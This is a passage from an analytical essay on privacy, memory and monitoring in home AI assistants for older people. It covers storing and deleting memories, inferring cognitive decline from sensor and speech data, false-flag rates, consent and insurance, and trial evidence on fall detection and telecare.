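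*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores exact private details separately from everything else. For example, it keeps a masked version of an email address in the memory it normally searches and the real address in a protected store. It releases the real address only if the task requires it and the user consents. This suits addresses and account numbers, but it would probably do less for the clinic visit, because the system looks for set types of private information and a remark about Jean's old doctor may not fit any of them.

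*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes a limit based on who was present. Each memory carries a list of the people who took part in the conversation it came from, and the software gives the memory to the model only if everyone who will see the answer is on that list. Ruth was alone when she made her three remarks, so the model wouldn't receive any of them when her daughter asked about lunch, and couldn't combine them. Her daughter couldn't learn even that Ruth was busy at ten unless Ruth chose to share the times of her appointments.

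In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model's input. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule itself, so the test checks the programming and provides little evidence about real homes. The rule also depends on the software identifying who is present, and a kitchen, unlike a group chat, has no list of members. When the software can't identify who is there, it uses only facts that anyone may see, so Ruth might be unable to ask about her own tablets at those times. The rule also lets the assistant's owner see everything, and the software might treat Ruth's daughter as the owner if she set up the account.

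Despite these problems, an audience limit seems the best protection against the clinic disclosure, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a secret in advance. It doesn't stop the assistant from bringing up facts in the wrong setting, since Ruth is allowed to see all her own memories.

### Correcting and deleting memories

A list of saved memories that Ruth can read and edit would help with plain mistakes. In research that Lin and colleagues review, editing an overconfident note made agents rely on it less. But the list wouldn't warn Ruth about the clinic disclosure, because she would see only three harmless lines. A screen that showed how the assistant would answer her daughter's likely questions would be more useful. The list could also let a prying relative with the password read a year of Ruth's confidences in five minutes.

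Deletion is harder once the assistant has combined notes. Suppose it has merged Ruth's three remarks into "Ruth attends the memory clinic; next visit on the 14th." If she deletes the remark about Jean, the merged note remains unless the software linked it to that remark, as with a recording and its transcript. With that link, the software could delete the merged note or rebuild it from the remaining remarks.

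Lin and colleagues describe a related experiment with agents that developed new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful original procedures recovered little of the agents' lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. Restoring an earlier version of the memory after a fault could also bring back something Ruth had since deleted.

According to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, disconnecting an app stops new data from coming in but doesn't delete past conversations that used its data. To remove all mention of an appointment, someone who disconnected a calendar would still have to find and delete every conversation that mentioned it.

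Jo and colleagues raise an objection to letting people delete memories. If a CareCall user erased the record of a serious health problem, officials might miss the chance to send help. This risk justifies explaining the consequences to someone who wants to delete a memory, but it is a weak reason to refuse someone who understands them, since they could have avoided the subject on the phone, as the man with high blood pressure did.

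### When the user can't check

In January, the assistant saves a note that Ruth takes a white tablet every morning. In March, her doctor tells her to stop. CareCall's software is designed to update a note like this when the person mentions the change, but Ruth forgets to mention it, so the assistant keeps reminding her to take the tablet. Most people would notice the mistake, but Ruth is used to the assistant being right when she is wrong, so she goes to look for the tablets.

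Notes can also be wrong from the start. Jo and colleagues found a few errors in CareCall's speech recognition, such as transcribing "toothache" as "stomachache". None of the people they interviewed had noticed a factual error in what the chatbot recalled, but the study didn't select people with memory problems, who might not recognise an error. An assistant can also use an accurate note tactlessly. A woman told CareCall that she had little appetite because she had lost most of her teeth. In later calls it asked how her teeth were, even though the loss was permanent.

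The lack of memory also caused distress. A woman with bad leg pain, who used the version without memory, sighed when it asked whether she exercised, because she had already told it about her leg. When it asked in a later call whether she was in pain, she answered, "You need to stop that. I'm always in pain."

Besides saving Ruth from repeating herself, an assistant's memory could help it work out which shop she means when she can't find the word "pharmacy". It could also remind her of the date of her grandson's birthday whenever she asks, even five times in an afternoon. These benefits are plausible, but the CareCall study can't show how large they are for people with failing memories. An assistant that saved nothing would avoid all the failures described here but would be much less useful to her.

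The assistant could date its notes and check them with Ruth: "In January you said you take a white tablet every morning. Is that still right?" But she may say yes because it sounds familiar, and a wrong note would then look newly confirmed. For medicines, the assistant should use a current list from her doctor or pharmacist, and suggest that she phone them if she says something different. If Ruth agrees, her sister could read through the other health notes every few months. The assistant can keep its note of the grandson's birthday until somebody corrects it.

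## Inferring cognitive decline from daily life

If Ruth keeps looking for tablets that her doctor has stopped, her assistant could correct its notes, but it could also treat the search as evidence about her mind. Software could combine it with her restless nights, slower walking and pauses on the phone to estimate whether she has mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Ruth wouldn't have to answer any questions, and the devices in her house already collect much of the data. Supporters hope to catch decline years before a doctor would, while people can still plan for it. But the estimate may be wrong, and even a correct one could reach Ruth's daughter before Ruth has decided whether she wants to know.

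### A change, an inference and a diagnosis

"Ruth's usual walking speed in the hall fell from 70 to 60 centimetres a second this year" describes a measured change. "Ruth probably has mild cognitive impairment" is a statistical inference, which software makes by comparing her with people whom doctors have assessed. A diagnosis is a judgement a clinician makes after talking to Ruth, testing her, and considering other causes such as depression, a thyroid problem or a new medicine.

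Diagnosing mild cognitive impairment (MCI) takes much more work than producing a score. In their Singapore pilot study, *Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment With In-Home Sensors*, Rawtaer, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) diagnosed MCI only if someone had noticed difficulties, tests confirmed them, and the person was still essentially independent and did not have dementia. A panel of experts then had to agree.

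Researchers often call sensor measures, such as counts of kitchen visits, "digital biomarkers", which makes them sound like medical tests. *Reinventing "N" in the A/T/N framework* argues that "digital phenotyping", the measurement of behaviour through devices, would be a more accurate term. That term is also better for families because it doesn't suggest that the device has detected a disease.

Even if Ruth is correctly diagnosed with MCI, she may not develop Alzheimer's disease. *Prediction of cognitive impairment through speech data analysis* cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of people with MCI progress to Alzheimer's each year.

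### How daily life becomes a score

The software first turns signals into measurements. To measure walking speed, researchers in Oregon put four motion sensors in a row on the ceiling, each with a view so narrow that it responds only when someone passes directly beneath it. If the first and last sensors are 1.8 metres apart and Ruth takes three seconds to walk between them, her speed is 60 centimetres a second.

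The software then summarises many such measurements. *Use of High-Frequency In-Home Monitoring Data May Reduce Sample Sizes* describes calculating a weekly average and a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. If Ruth's speed averages 60 with a standard deviation of 9, her coefficient is 15 per cent. Other devices record, for example, how often she gets out of bed, when she opens her pillbox, how many days a month she uses her computer, and how long she pauses between words.

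Finally, researchers give a program these measures for people with and without a diagnosis, and it finds the combination that best separates the two groups. It then uses Ruth's measures to calculate a score for which group she resembles more. She may resemble people with MCI because she has it, or because she has arthritis, takes a diuretic and has stopped using the computer now that her grandson has given her a tablet.

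### The Singapore study

Sensors In-home for Elder Wellbeing (SINEW) is the best-known current attempt to infer cognitive decline in ordinary homes. Its pilot, by Rawtaer and colleagues, followed 49 people who lived alone, 28 of them with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), for two months. Those with MCI took fewer steps (3,407 a day against 4,033), slept with more interruptions and missed slightly more medication, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. *Beyond single-modality screening*, a 2026 paper, nevertheless cites the pilot as showing that sensor measures "distinguished MCI from healthy cognition".

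Some of the pilot's readings are hard to believe. The healthy participants went out about once a day and, according to the sensors, forgot their keys 21 times a month. People who live alone would soon notice if they left without their keys on two out of three outings. It seems more likely that the electronic tags on the keys often failed, or that people carried another set.

DHInsights' *Home sensors could flag dementia earlier than doctors* (2025) reports early findings from 87 people with an average age of 76, out of the 200 that researchers plan to follow in the main study. Those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) were less active, slept worse and were more likely to forget things. One program that classified participants from the sensor data had an F1 score of 0.91. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases a program finds with how often its flags are right.

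The headline is overstated. The researchers train and test their programs against clinicians' diagnoses, so they can't show that the programs are better than the clinicians. The programs might do better than a brief memory questionnaire, which would still be useful.

Singapore Management University's own account, *The Science of SINEW Project* (2025), reports that a model trained on 63 people was over 90 per cent accurate and that the project had recruited more than 200 participants. In *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline*, Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues (2026) give a lower figure, 138 participants by June 2025, and say that the full analysis had not begun.

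The most detailed results come from Subagdja and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Home Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection*. They used five years of data from 81 people whose cognitive status was known. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.85 on weekly records and correctly classified 87 per cent of the records from people without mild cognitive impairment. These results were achieved even though 83 per cent of the weekly step counts and 76 per cent of the sleep data were missing.

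These figures are open to serious doubt. The 81 people produced about 10,000 weekly records, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the rest. They don't say whether they kept all of one person's records on the same side of the split. If Ruth's records from March were in the training data and those from April were in the test data, the model could classify the April records correctly by recognising her habits, without having learned anything about MCI. A family buying the system would need to know how well it works on someone new. The researchers did hold back one participant entirely, and the scores broadly followed that person's clinical assessments over several years, but one person is too few to resolve the doubt.

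This model has the advantage that people can read its rules. One of the strongest rules for MCI describes someone who seldom moves between rooms and never enters the kitchen. A rule for normal cognition describes almost the same movements in someone who also forgets medication moderately often. Forgetting medication is an odd sign of normal cognition. Missing data might explain it, but a doctor would be right to ask about this before relying on either rule.

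People may also change the measurements by trying to protect their privacy. The university describes a 97-year-old participant, Julie, who changes her clothes in the bathroom because she worries that the sensors can see her. Each trip adds movement around the home, which the model tends to associate with good health.

### The Oregon research

The Oregon Center for Aging and Technology (ORCATECH) has studied the same question for longer. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* (Lyons, Austin and colleagues, 2015) reviews ORCATECH's work in more than 480 homes, some of them monitored for eight years.

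One study recorded 230,000 computer sessions by 113 people, 38 of whom had mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The two groups used their computers about equally at first, but over three years those with MCI used them on fewer days and for less time. Such a decline is a more convincing sign than a single low reading because it is a change from people's own past use. In another study, volunteers without any diagnosis took vitamin C twice a day from an electronic pillbox. Those who did slightly worse on a cognitive test took both pills on 64 per cent of days, compared with 87 per cent for the others.

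The results for walking were less consistent. In a study of 14 people, walking speed varied twice as much in those with MCI as in those without it. In a later study of 93 people, those whose MCI mainly affected abilities other than memory were more likely to walk slowly and to be in either the most variable or the least variable group. Both a very uneven pace and a very even one could therefore be a warning sign.

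Some signs of MCI are reversed from one study to another. The Singapore researchers associate MCI with broken sleep, but in Oregon, people with the kind of MCI that affects memory slept with fewer disturbances than healthy people. Several of the Singapore rules for MCI involve few trips to the kitchen, while *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* describes a study in which people with MCI used the kitchen more than others did. Differences in the type of MCI, the layout of homes or local habits might explain this. Until researchers know the reason, a company can't safely apply a rule from one place in another. Most participants in this field have been white, urban and educated, as Moon and colleagues point out, so the risk of error is greater for everyone else.

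These Oregon results are mostly differences between groups, and groups can differ on average while overlapping so much that the measure is of little use for assessing one person. Akl and colleagues tried to classify individuals, 79 healthy people and 18 with MCI. According to *Current State of Non-wearable Sensor Technologies for Monitoring Activity Patterns*, the most useful information was how walking speed changed over the weeks, together with the person's age and gender. Age is a legitimate predictor, but if a score depends heavily on it, Ruth's score partly reflects that she is 82 rather than anything the sensors detected.

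Lyons and colleagues also warn that a steady routine doesn't rule out decline, because some people with dementia may stick to rigid habits to hide it or cope with it. Hearing that "Ruth's week was much as usual" could therefore reassure her daughter even if Ruth is declining.

### Speech and conversation

Speech could reveal more than movement, since finding words and following a thought depend directly on the abilities that decline. Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025), in *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, combined many studies and estimated that speech analysis detects 80 per cent of people with MCI (sensitivity) and correctly clears 77 per cent of people without it (specificity). Sensitivity varied widely, with one study detecting 44 per cent of cases and another 89 per cent. Most of the studies also gave people a set task, such as describing a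 picture, which produces speech that is easier to analyse than everyday conversation at home.

*Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on who is being tested. The researchers' model analyses the sound of speech without a transcript. On an established English collection that includes nobody with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), it distinguished healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease with 89 per cent accuracy. The researchers then tested the approach on recordings from 166 people at two Beijing hospitals, grouped by test scores as normal, MCI or dementia. Accuracy fell to between 51 and 64 per cent, depending on the speaking task.

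Sorting people into three groups is harder than sorting them into two, so some of that drop was inevitable. The model did best when people spoke freely for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health, the task most like ordinary conversation. Training on several collections and combining the four tasks raised accuracy to 70 per cent, but the model still put three people in ten in the wrong group.

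The model also writes an explanation, such as that the speaker hesitated or struggled for words. Experienced clinicians found these explanations relevant and mostly faithful to the recordings, but the researchers didn't ask them to judge whether the classification was right. If Ruth did hesitate, her daughter could find that observation very persuasive, even if the model is wrong about the cause.

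Short recordings also make impairment harder to detect. *SpeechDETECT*, which describes a speech-analysis tool published in July 2026, reports an AUC of 0.80 on a standard collection and 0.70 on varied recordings of up to 30 seconds. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person with impairment above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the short recordings, the 40 per cent of people with the highest scores included about 63 per cent of those with impairment, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random selection of the same size.

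Researchers have also begun to use real conversations. *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia*, a 2026 study, recorded patients talking with nurses on routine home visits. In early results, software detected impairment better when it analyzed the nurse's speech and the rhythm of the exchange as well as the patient's speech. Conversations reveal how well someone keeps up, but a nurse who already suspects a problem may speak more slowly and repeat herself, and then the software would partly be detecting the nurse's suspicion.

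Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025) point out in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology-directed tasks* that people slow down when they speak to technology, and slow speech is a proposed sign of impairment. A program that learned what normal speech sounds like from conversations between people might therefore mistake Ruth's careful speech to her kitchen speaker for a symptom.

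### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false flags when most of the people it checks are healthy. Suppose a company checks 1,000 older customers, of whom 15 per cent have mild cognitive impairment (MCI), with a test that has 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. The test correctly flags 120 of the 150 people with MCI and wrongly flags 170 of the 850 without it. Of the 290 flags, 41 per cent are therefore correct. This share is the test's positive predictive value.

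In general, if *p* is the share of people with the condition, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Moon and colleagues cite research estimating that 6 to 20 per cent of people aged 60 to 89 have MCI. The same test gives very different results in a population where 6 per cent have MCI, in one where 20 per cent do, and in a clinic where half the patients do.

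| People with MCI, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 188 | 20% |
| 150 | 120 | 170 | 41% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

This is another reason for caution about the Singapore results. More than a third of the labeled weekly records came from people with MCI, so the program's flags would be right less often among ordinary customers, even if it worked equally well on them.

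How far a flag can be trusted also depends on who is flagged. Ruth has been losing words and missing appointments, so her chance of having MCI was above average before any software assessed her. If it was 50 per cent, a flag from this test would raise it to 80 per cent. For a neighbour with no symptoms, the same flag would more likely be wrong than right. But Ruth already had a good reason to see her doctor, so she learns less from the flag.

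A clear result is more dependable than a flag. In the first example, 680 of the 710 people who weren't flagged, or 96 per cent, didn't have MCI. That is only 11 percentage points higher than the 85 per cent of the whole group who didn't have it.

### Checking every month

A home system tests people repeatedly, so the chance of a false flag grows over time. Suppose it runs a much stricter check every month, one that wrongly flags only 5 per cent of healthy people each time. If the errors are independent, about 46 per cent of healthy people would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). With weekly checks, the figure would be about 93 per cent.

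In practice, errors often recur in the same people. If the system wrongly flags the same 5 per cent of healthy people every month, only that 5 per cent ever receive a false flag. For a real product, the figure probably lies between 5 and 46 per cent. Recurring errors affect fewer people but are worse for each of them. A man who walks slowly because of an old hip injury may be flagged twelve times in a year, and his family may take the last eleven flags as confirmation of the first, although the injury caused all twelve.

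The company could wait for two flags in a row before telling anyone. If errors are independent, this would cut the share of healthy people flagged within a year to under 3 per cent, but it would also delay warnings by a month and miss some cases. It would not help the man with the bad hip, who needs someone to ask him about his hip.

Visitors cause errors of both kinds, because motion sensors can't tell people apart. Miller, in *Remote Passive Sensing of Older Adults' Activities and Function*, warns that people may stop believing the system if it raises too many false alarms. They may then ignore a correct flag too.

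### What a flag can cost

If the assistant wrongly flags Ruth for cognitive decline, she might worry, pay for tests, stop driving or hand over her bank card because of a disease she doesn't have. A correct flag can lead to the same losses. Some of them may be justified, and the harm then comes from how they are handled. For example, her daughter might take over every bill when Ruth only needed help with one.

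The evidence for these harms varies a good deal.

| Possible harm | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Distress at unwanted knowledge | Research on genetic risk finds little on average; scores from home sensors are largely untested |
| Relatives restricting her | Documented with sensors and fall detectors, though not specifically with decline scores |
| Losing her driving licence | An established consequence of some dementia diagnoses; feared after a mere flag |
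| Losing control of her money | Known to happen when families doubt someone's memory; feared after a flag |
| Pressure to move | A fear older people express about monitoring in general |
| Refusal of insurance | An established risk after a diagnosis for some policies; feared for home-sensor scores |

The best evidence on whether learning about dementia risk causes distress comes from genetic testing. In a trial that Robert Green and colleagues published in 2009, 162 adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease took a test for a gene variant that raises the risk. Those who learned their results were no more anxious or depressed over the following year than those who didn't. But the participants had volunteered to find out, the researchers had excluded very anxious people, and counsellors explained the results. An AI assistant that reports signs of decline in a weekly email to the person's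 daughter provides none of these protections.

Knowing about a risk of decline may also affect memory itself. In a 2014 study of healthy older people who carried this variant, Tara Lineweaver and colleagues found that those who knew they carried it rated their memories as worse, and did worse on a memory test, than those who didn't know. If a false warning from an assistant has a similar effect, it could help produce the symptoms that seem to confirm it. That effect can't be assumed, though, because learning a gene test result is different from learning a sensor score.

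Doctors in California must report dementia severe enough to affect driving, and drivers in Britain must report their own dementia diagnosis. A sensor score triggers neither duty, but Ruth's daughter can still hide the car keys because of one, without waiting for a diagnosis or a report. A driving assessment would be fairer because it tests the ability in question. Direct assessments would also be fairer when the concern is managing money or decision-making capacity.

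### The case for finding out early

*Listening for Alzheimer's clues* cites estimates that only 8 per cent of older Americans with MCI receive a formal diagnosis, and that about 40 per cent of dementia cases go undiagnosed. Doctors' appointments are short, and patients may not remember or mention the relevant changes. Sensors could supply a year of observations that neither Ruth nor her daughter could recall accurately.

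Some causes of confusion are treatable. If Ruth's comes from a lack of vitamin B12 or a badly chosen medicine, early treatment could restore much of what she has lost. This is probably the strongest medical argument for following up a flag, and it holds even when the flag is wrong about MCI.

For Alzheimer's disease itself, the benefits are smaller. The drug lecanemab is for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, so anyone who finds out late may miss the chance to take it. In its main trial, an 18-month study of about 1,800 people, it slowed decline by 27 per cent. That came to 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, a difference that some patients may not notice, and the drug can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. Doctors also can't prescribe it based on a sensor score alone, because they need to confirm that the patient's brain contains amyloid, the protein the drug removes.

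Even without a drug to treat her decline, Ruth can plan if she learns of it early. While she can still decide, she can choose a proxy, write a will, tell her sister what she wants from monitoring, or visit her brother in Canada this year rather than next. People who find out only when they have advanced dementia can no longer make these choices.

But finding more cases doesn't necessarily make people better off. In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for cognitive impairment in older people without symptoms. An Indiana trial of about 4,000 patients, published that year, found that screening in doctors' offices neither improved quality of life after a year nor increased depression or anxiety. The trial didn't test continuous screening by a company that reports to people's relatives.

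### The right not to know

A right not to know is a claim that others shouldn't force people to learn about their own health. Ruth might reason that she has perhaps three good years left and doesn't want to spend them watching for symptoms. Her choice may be reasonable. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, choose not to take the genetic test for it, even though its result is far more certain than any sensor score.

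The main objection is that a person's ignorance of their own decline can hurt others. If Ruth can no longer drive safely, the safety of a child crossing the road outweighs any wish she has not to know. Her daughter may also need to arrange care. These are good reasons to tell Ruth about a specific danger, but they don't require telling her the probability that she has a disease. Telling her that she has had two near misses at the junction is kinder and more useful than telling her that she probably has mild cognitive impairment.

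Patients agree to every medical test before seeing the results, so doctors explain beforehand what the test might find. Ruth could get the same kind of explanation, which answers the objection that she can't make an informed choice about information she hasn't seen. In *Digital Measurement of Subjective Experiences in Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias (AD/ADRD)*, Depp, Holden and Granholm (2025) similarly recommend that researchers ask participants whether they want their individual results.

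Someone has to ask Ruth whether she would like to hear about changes in her memory before the software calculates anything, because asking after the assistant has flagged her would reveal the result. If she says no, the company should leave the function off. Calculating the score and hiding it from her would leave a record that others could find. Telling only her daughter would be worse, because Ruth would probably work it out from the sudden phone calls and realize that her daughter had known first.

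She could also choose something in between, such as having the software report a persistent change only to her doctor, who would first check her medicines and her hip and ask what she wants to know. A clinician would then review the inference before anything reached her family. Doctors would also have more false alarms to deal with, so this would work only if flags were rare.

### When the software is a medical device

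In the United States, a product generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, is not a medical device. So a summary such as "Ruth walked less this week" probably needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while a feature meant to detect early signs of dementia is probably a device.

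The FDA judges a maker's intention from its advertising as well as its labels. A company that promises to "spot dementia early" can't escape the rules by adding in small print that the product doesn't diagnose anything. The exemption for some software that helps health professionals make decisions doesn't cover software that advises a patient's family.

The European Union's definition is broader in that it explicitly includes software intended to predict or monitor disease. If doctors are meant to use the output for diagnosis, an independent body normally has to assess the software before it goes on sale. A "memory wellness score" is harder to classify under either definition. A sensible regulator would ask what a family is supposed to do when the score drops. If they are supposed to see a doctor about dementia, the score works as a screening test, whatever the company calls it.

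Approval would not settle whether Ruth wanted to know, or who else should receive the result. A regulator can check whether a product detects what its maker says it detects, in the people the maker studied.

### What insurers may use

Cuadra and colleagues suggest that a "predatory insurer" might misuse what people reveal to a voice assistant, but they give no actual case. How worried Ruth should be depends on the type of insurance.

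The Affordable Care Act stops most American health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of an existing condition, and Medicare, the public programme for people over 65, doesn't base its basic premiums on health. Private policies that top up Medicare offer less protection, because in most states insurers can consider an applicant's health after an initial enrolment period.

Applicants for long-term care insurance, which pays for help at home or in a care home, have much weaker protection. Insurers can generally ask about memory problems and turn applicants down because of them. The federal law against genetic discrimination doesn't apply to this kind of insurance, and a sensor score isn't genetic information anyway. Insurers reasonably argue that if people could learn privately that they were likely to need care and then buy cover at the standard price, premiums would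 rise for everyone else.

An insurer is more likely to learn about a flag from Ruth's medical records, or by asking her, than by buying data from a sensor company. If a company did sell scores for insurance decisions, it could fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law at issue in *TransUnion*. Under that law, a reporting agency must have a person's consent before it gives an insurer medical information, and an insurer must tell people when it turns them down because of a report. But the insurer can ask for that consent on the application form, and an applicant who refuses might not get the policy.

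British law lets insurers treat disabled people differently if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source and act reasonably. An unvalidated score from a kitchen speaker would be a poor basis for doing so. EU data protection law gives extra protection to health information, including information that software infers, so an insurer would usually need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it.

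At 82, Ruth would struggle to buy long-term care insurance whatever her score. Her daughter may be at the age when people usually apply, and the kitchen speaker also records her voice whenever she visits.

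## How much safety monitoring provides

Families who know about these risks may still want sensors because they expect the sensors to keep someone safe. Ruth's daughter could argue that monitoring prevents serious harm, that nothing less intrusive works as well, and that the benefit outweighs the intrusion. Evidence can test the first two claims, but the third depends partly on what Ruth values.

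Detecting a fall prevents harm only if help arrives sooner than it otherwise would have, and if the earlier help improves the person's health or lets them stay at home longer. A company can truthfully say that its sensor detects 99 per cent of falls without knowing whether those detections led to earlier help or better outcomes.

### Hours on the floor

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, most of them in Cambridge, England, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, and 20 of those lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Lying on the floor that long was associated with serious injuries, hospital admissions and later moves into care. It didn't necessarily cause all of these, since an injury such as a broken hip can be the reason someone can't get up. But hours on the floor can lead to pressure sores,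 dehydration and pneumonia.

Many participants had a pendant or a call bell, but in most of the falls that led to a long wait, nobody used it. Some thought alarms were irrelevant to them or worried about their independence, and others had practical difficulties. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long wait, although the estimate is very uncertain. The people who most need a pendant may be the least able to use it, which is probably the best argument for passive monitoring.

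### Detecting a fall

Most fall detectors have had little testing on real falls. *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reviewed 243 studies and found only 21 that tested a system on people aged 65 or over in real or partly real conditions. More than half of the 243 relied mainly on simulated falls in laboratories.

*A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* cites software that detected 99.05 per cent of falls in the laboratory and correctly dismissed 99.68 per cent of other movements. Suppose Ruth falls twice a year and also makes 100 sudden movements a week that the software has to classify, such as dropping into a chair. At that accuracy, it would raise about 17 false alarms a year (0.32 per cent of 5,200 movements) along with two real ones. Detecting falls is harder in real homes, where sensors slip,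 furniture gets in the way and people move unpredictably.

*Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025) reports the alarms from a system that 180 people in and around Berlin used for up to a year. Each person had eight motion sensors, an emergency button and a necklace that detected falls. Of the 1,897 alarms, half were accidental and many others were tests or technical notices. Only 22, or about one in 86, were emergencies in which someone needed help. Fourteen alarms came from staff noticing something unusual in the monitoring data, which is the part of the system most like Ruth's. None of those 14 turned out to be serious.

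### A rescue in Wuxi

林 and 乐 describe a case in which monitoring brought help quickly. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, a radar device in the Chinese city of Wuxi signalled that an older woman, whom they call Grandma Li, had left her bed. A customer service worker responded within three seconds, saw that the device detected nobody nearby, and phoned Grandma Li three times without an answer. At 1:15 the worker called her family, who set off for her home. They rang back at 1:26 to say she had slipped in the living room and had grazes. At 1:29 the worker called an ambulance, which took her to hospital. The next day her family said she was stable, and that without prompt treatment the consequences would have been unthinkable.

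The alert was for leaving the bed, not for falling. The rescue also depended on a worker who took the unanswered calls seriously and on relatives who could get there within 11 minutes, whereas Ruth's daughter would have needed two hours.

Grandma Li's family may be right about what the alert prevented, but nobody can know what would have happened without it. She might have lain there until morning or got up by herself ten minutes later. Rescues also attract more publicity than nights when a device failed or woke someone for nothing. The story doesn't include how many other alerts the service handled. Most people who get out of bed at one in the morning are fine. To estimate the average benefit, researchers have to compare many monitored people, including those the system didn't help, with similar people who aren't monitored.

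Even the effect on how long people wait for help after a fall is poorly measured. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed video of 26 real falls by three frail older people. They spent an average of 11 minutes on the floor when someone used a call alarm, and 28 minutes when they were alone and nobody used one. With so few falls, the difference could easily be chance. Staff took eight minutes on average to respond to a call, and once took 33.

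### Trials in people's homes

The largest trial, the Whole Systems Demonstrator, recruited 2,600 people with social care needs in three parts of England. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) compared telecare (alarms and sensors linked to a monitoring centre) with usual care, which could include a pendant. The trial randomly assigned doctors' practices to offer telecare or usual care. Over a year, 46.8 per cent of the telecare group went into hospital, compared with 49.2 per cent of the usual-care group. This difference was statistically significant under one method of adjusting for differences between the groups, but not under another. In each group, about 9 per cent died and about 3 per cent moved permanently into a care home during the year. So few people moved into care homes that the trial could have missed a substantial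 effect on those moves.

An average can also hide benefits to some people. Li, Allore and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, reanalysed quality-of-life data from 1,189 participants in the Whole Systems Demonstrator. They again found no average effect, but their model suggested that telecare helped some subgroups. They call this part of the analysis exploratory, so the subgroup finding needs further testing before families can use it to judge whether a relative is likely to benefit.

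The British ATTILA trial is more relevant to Ruth's future because its participants had dementia or cognitive difficulties that suggested it. In *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 248 people to receive a full package of devices chosen after a needs assessment and 247 to receive only basic devices: smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm.

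People with the full package started out less impaired than the others. After adjustment for this difference, they moved into care at 0.84 times the rate of the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12). This result is compatible with a reduction of more than a third, no effect, or a small increase. The reasons people moved also differed between the groups.

| Main reason for moving into care | Full package | Basic package |
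|---|---|---|
| Could no longer manage daily activities | 14 | 29 |
| Wandering | 5 | 13 |
| Concerns about safety | 12 | 4 |

Howard and colleagues suggest that the full package may have helped some people stay at home while making other families more aware of dangers, so that they arranged a move sooner. If so, a system that families buy to postpone a move can also bring it forward. But the numbers are small, and when researchers compare many reasons, some will differ by chance.

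Participants with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower, by 0.105 quality-adjusted life years over two years, or about 38 days in full health. This finding is shaky because many ratings were missing and ratings by carers showed no such difference. *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* (Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues, 2021), the trial's full report, adds that the full package didn't make carers any less burdened, depressed or anxious.

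ATTILA's main weakness is that the devices people received often didn't match their assessed needs. Recruitment ended in 2016, so a supporter of monitoring can fairly say that the trial tested old equipment that was carelessly provided. But Howard and colleagues point out that careless provision was normal practice in England. A better system might get better results, but its makers would need a trial to show that.

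Two newer studies tested systems more like Ruth's. One, by Zoellick and colleagues in Berlin, compared its participants with 708 similar people from health insurance records and found no clear difference in emergency treatment or hospital stays. The study wasn't randomised. Most participants were also fairly healthy, so the system may have had little to prevent.

*Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Queensland, Australia, that randomly assigned 195 people already receiving care at home and analysed data from 130 of them. Software learned each monitored person's routine for 21 days, then flagged changes in activities such as washing and preparing meals. After six months, the monitored group scored slightly higher on a measure of social care-related quality of life. By twelve months the difference was smaller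 and no longer statistically significant, perhaps partly because of the pandemic. Care providers aimed to check the data only on business days and to contact someone after two unusual days in a row. That could help them notice that a client had stopped cooking, but someone who fell on a Friday evening could have waited until Monday.

### Cameras in nursing homes

The most favourable result comes from three French nursing homes. In *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*, Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 213 residents to have either a camera system in their rooms at night or no cameras. The system alerted staff when it detected a fall. If staff needed to understand how the fall had happened, a committee could let a doctor watch the recording and change the resident's care. Residents with cameras averaged 0.24 serious falls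 a year, compared with 0.49 for those without.

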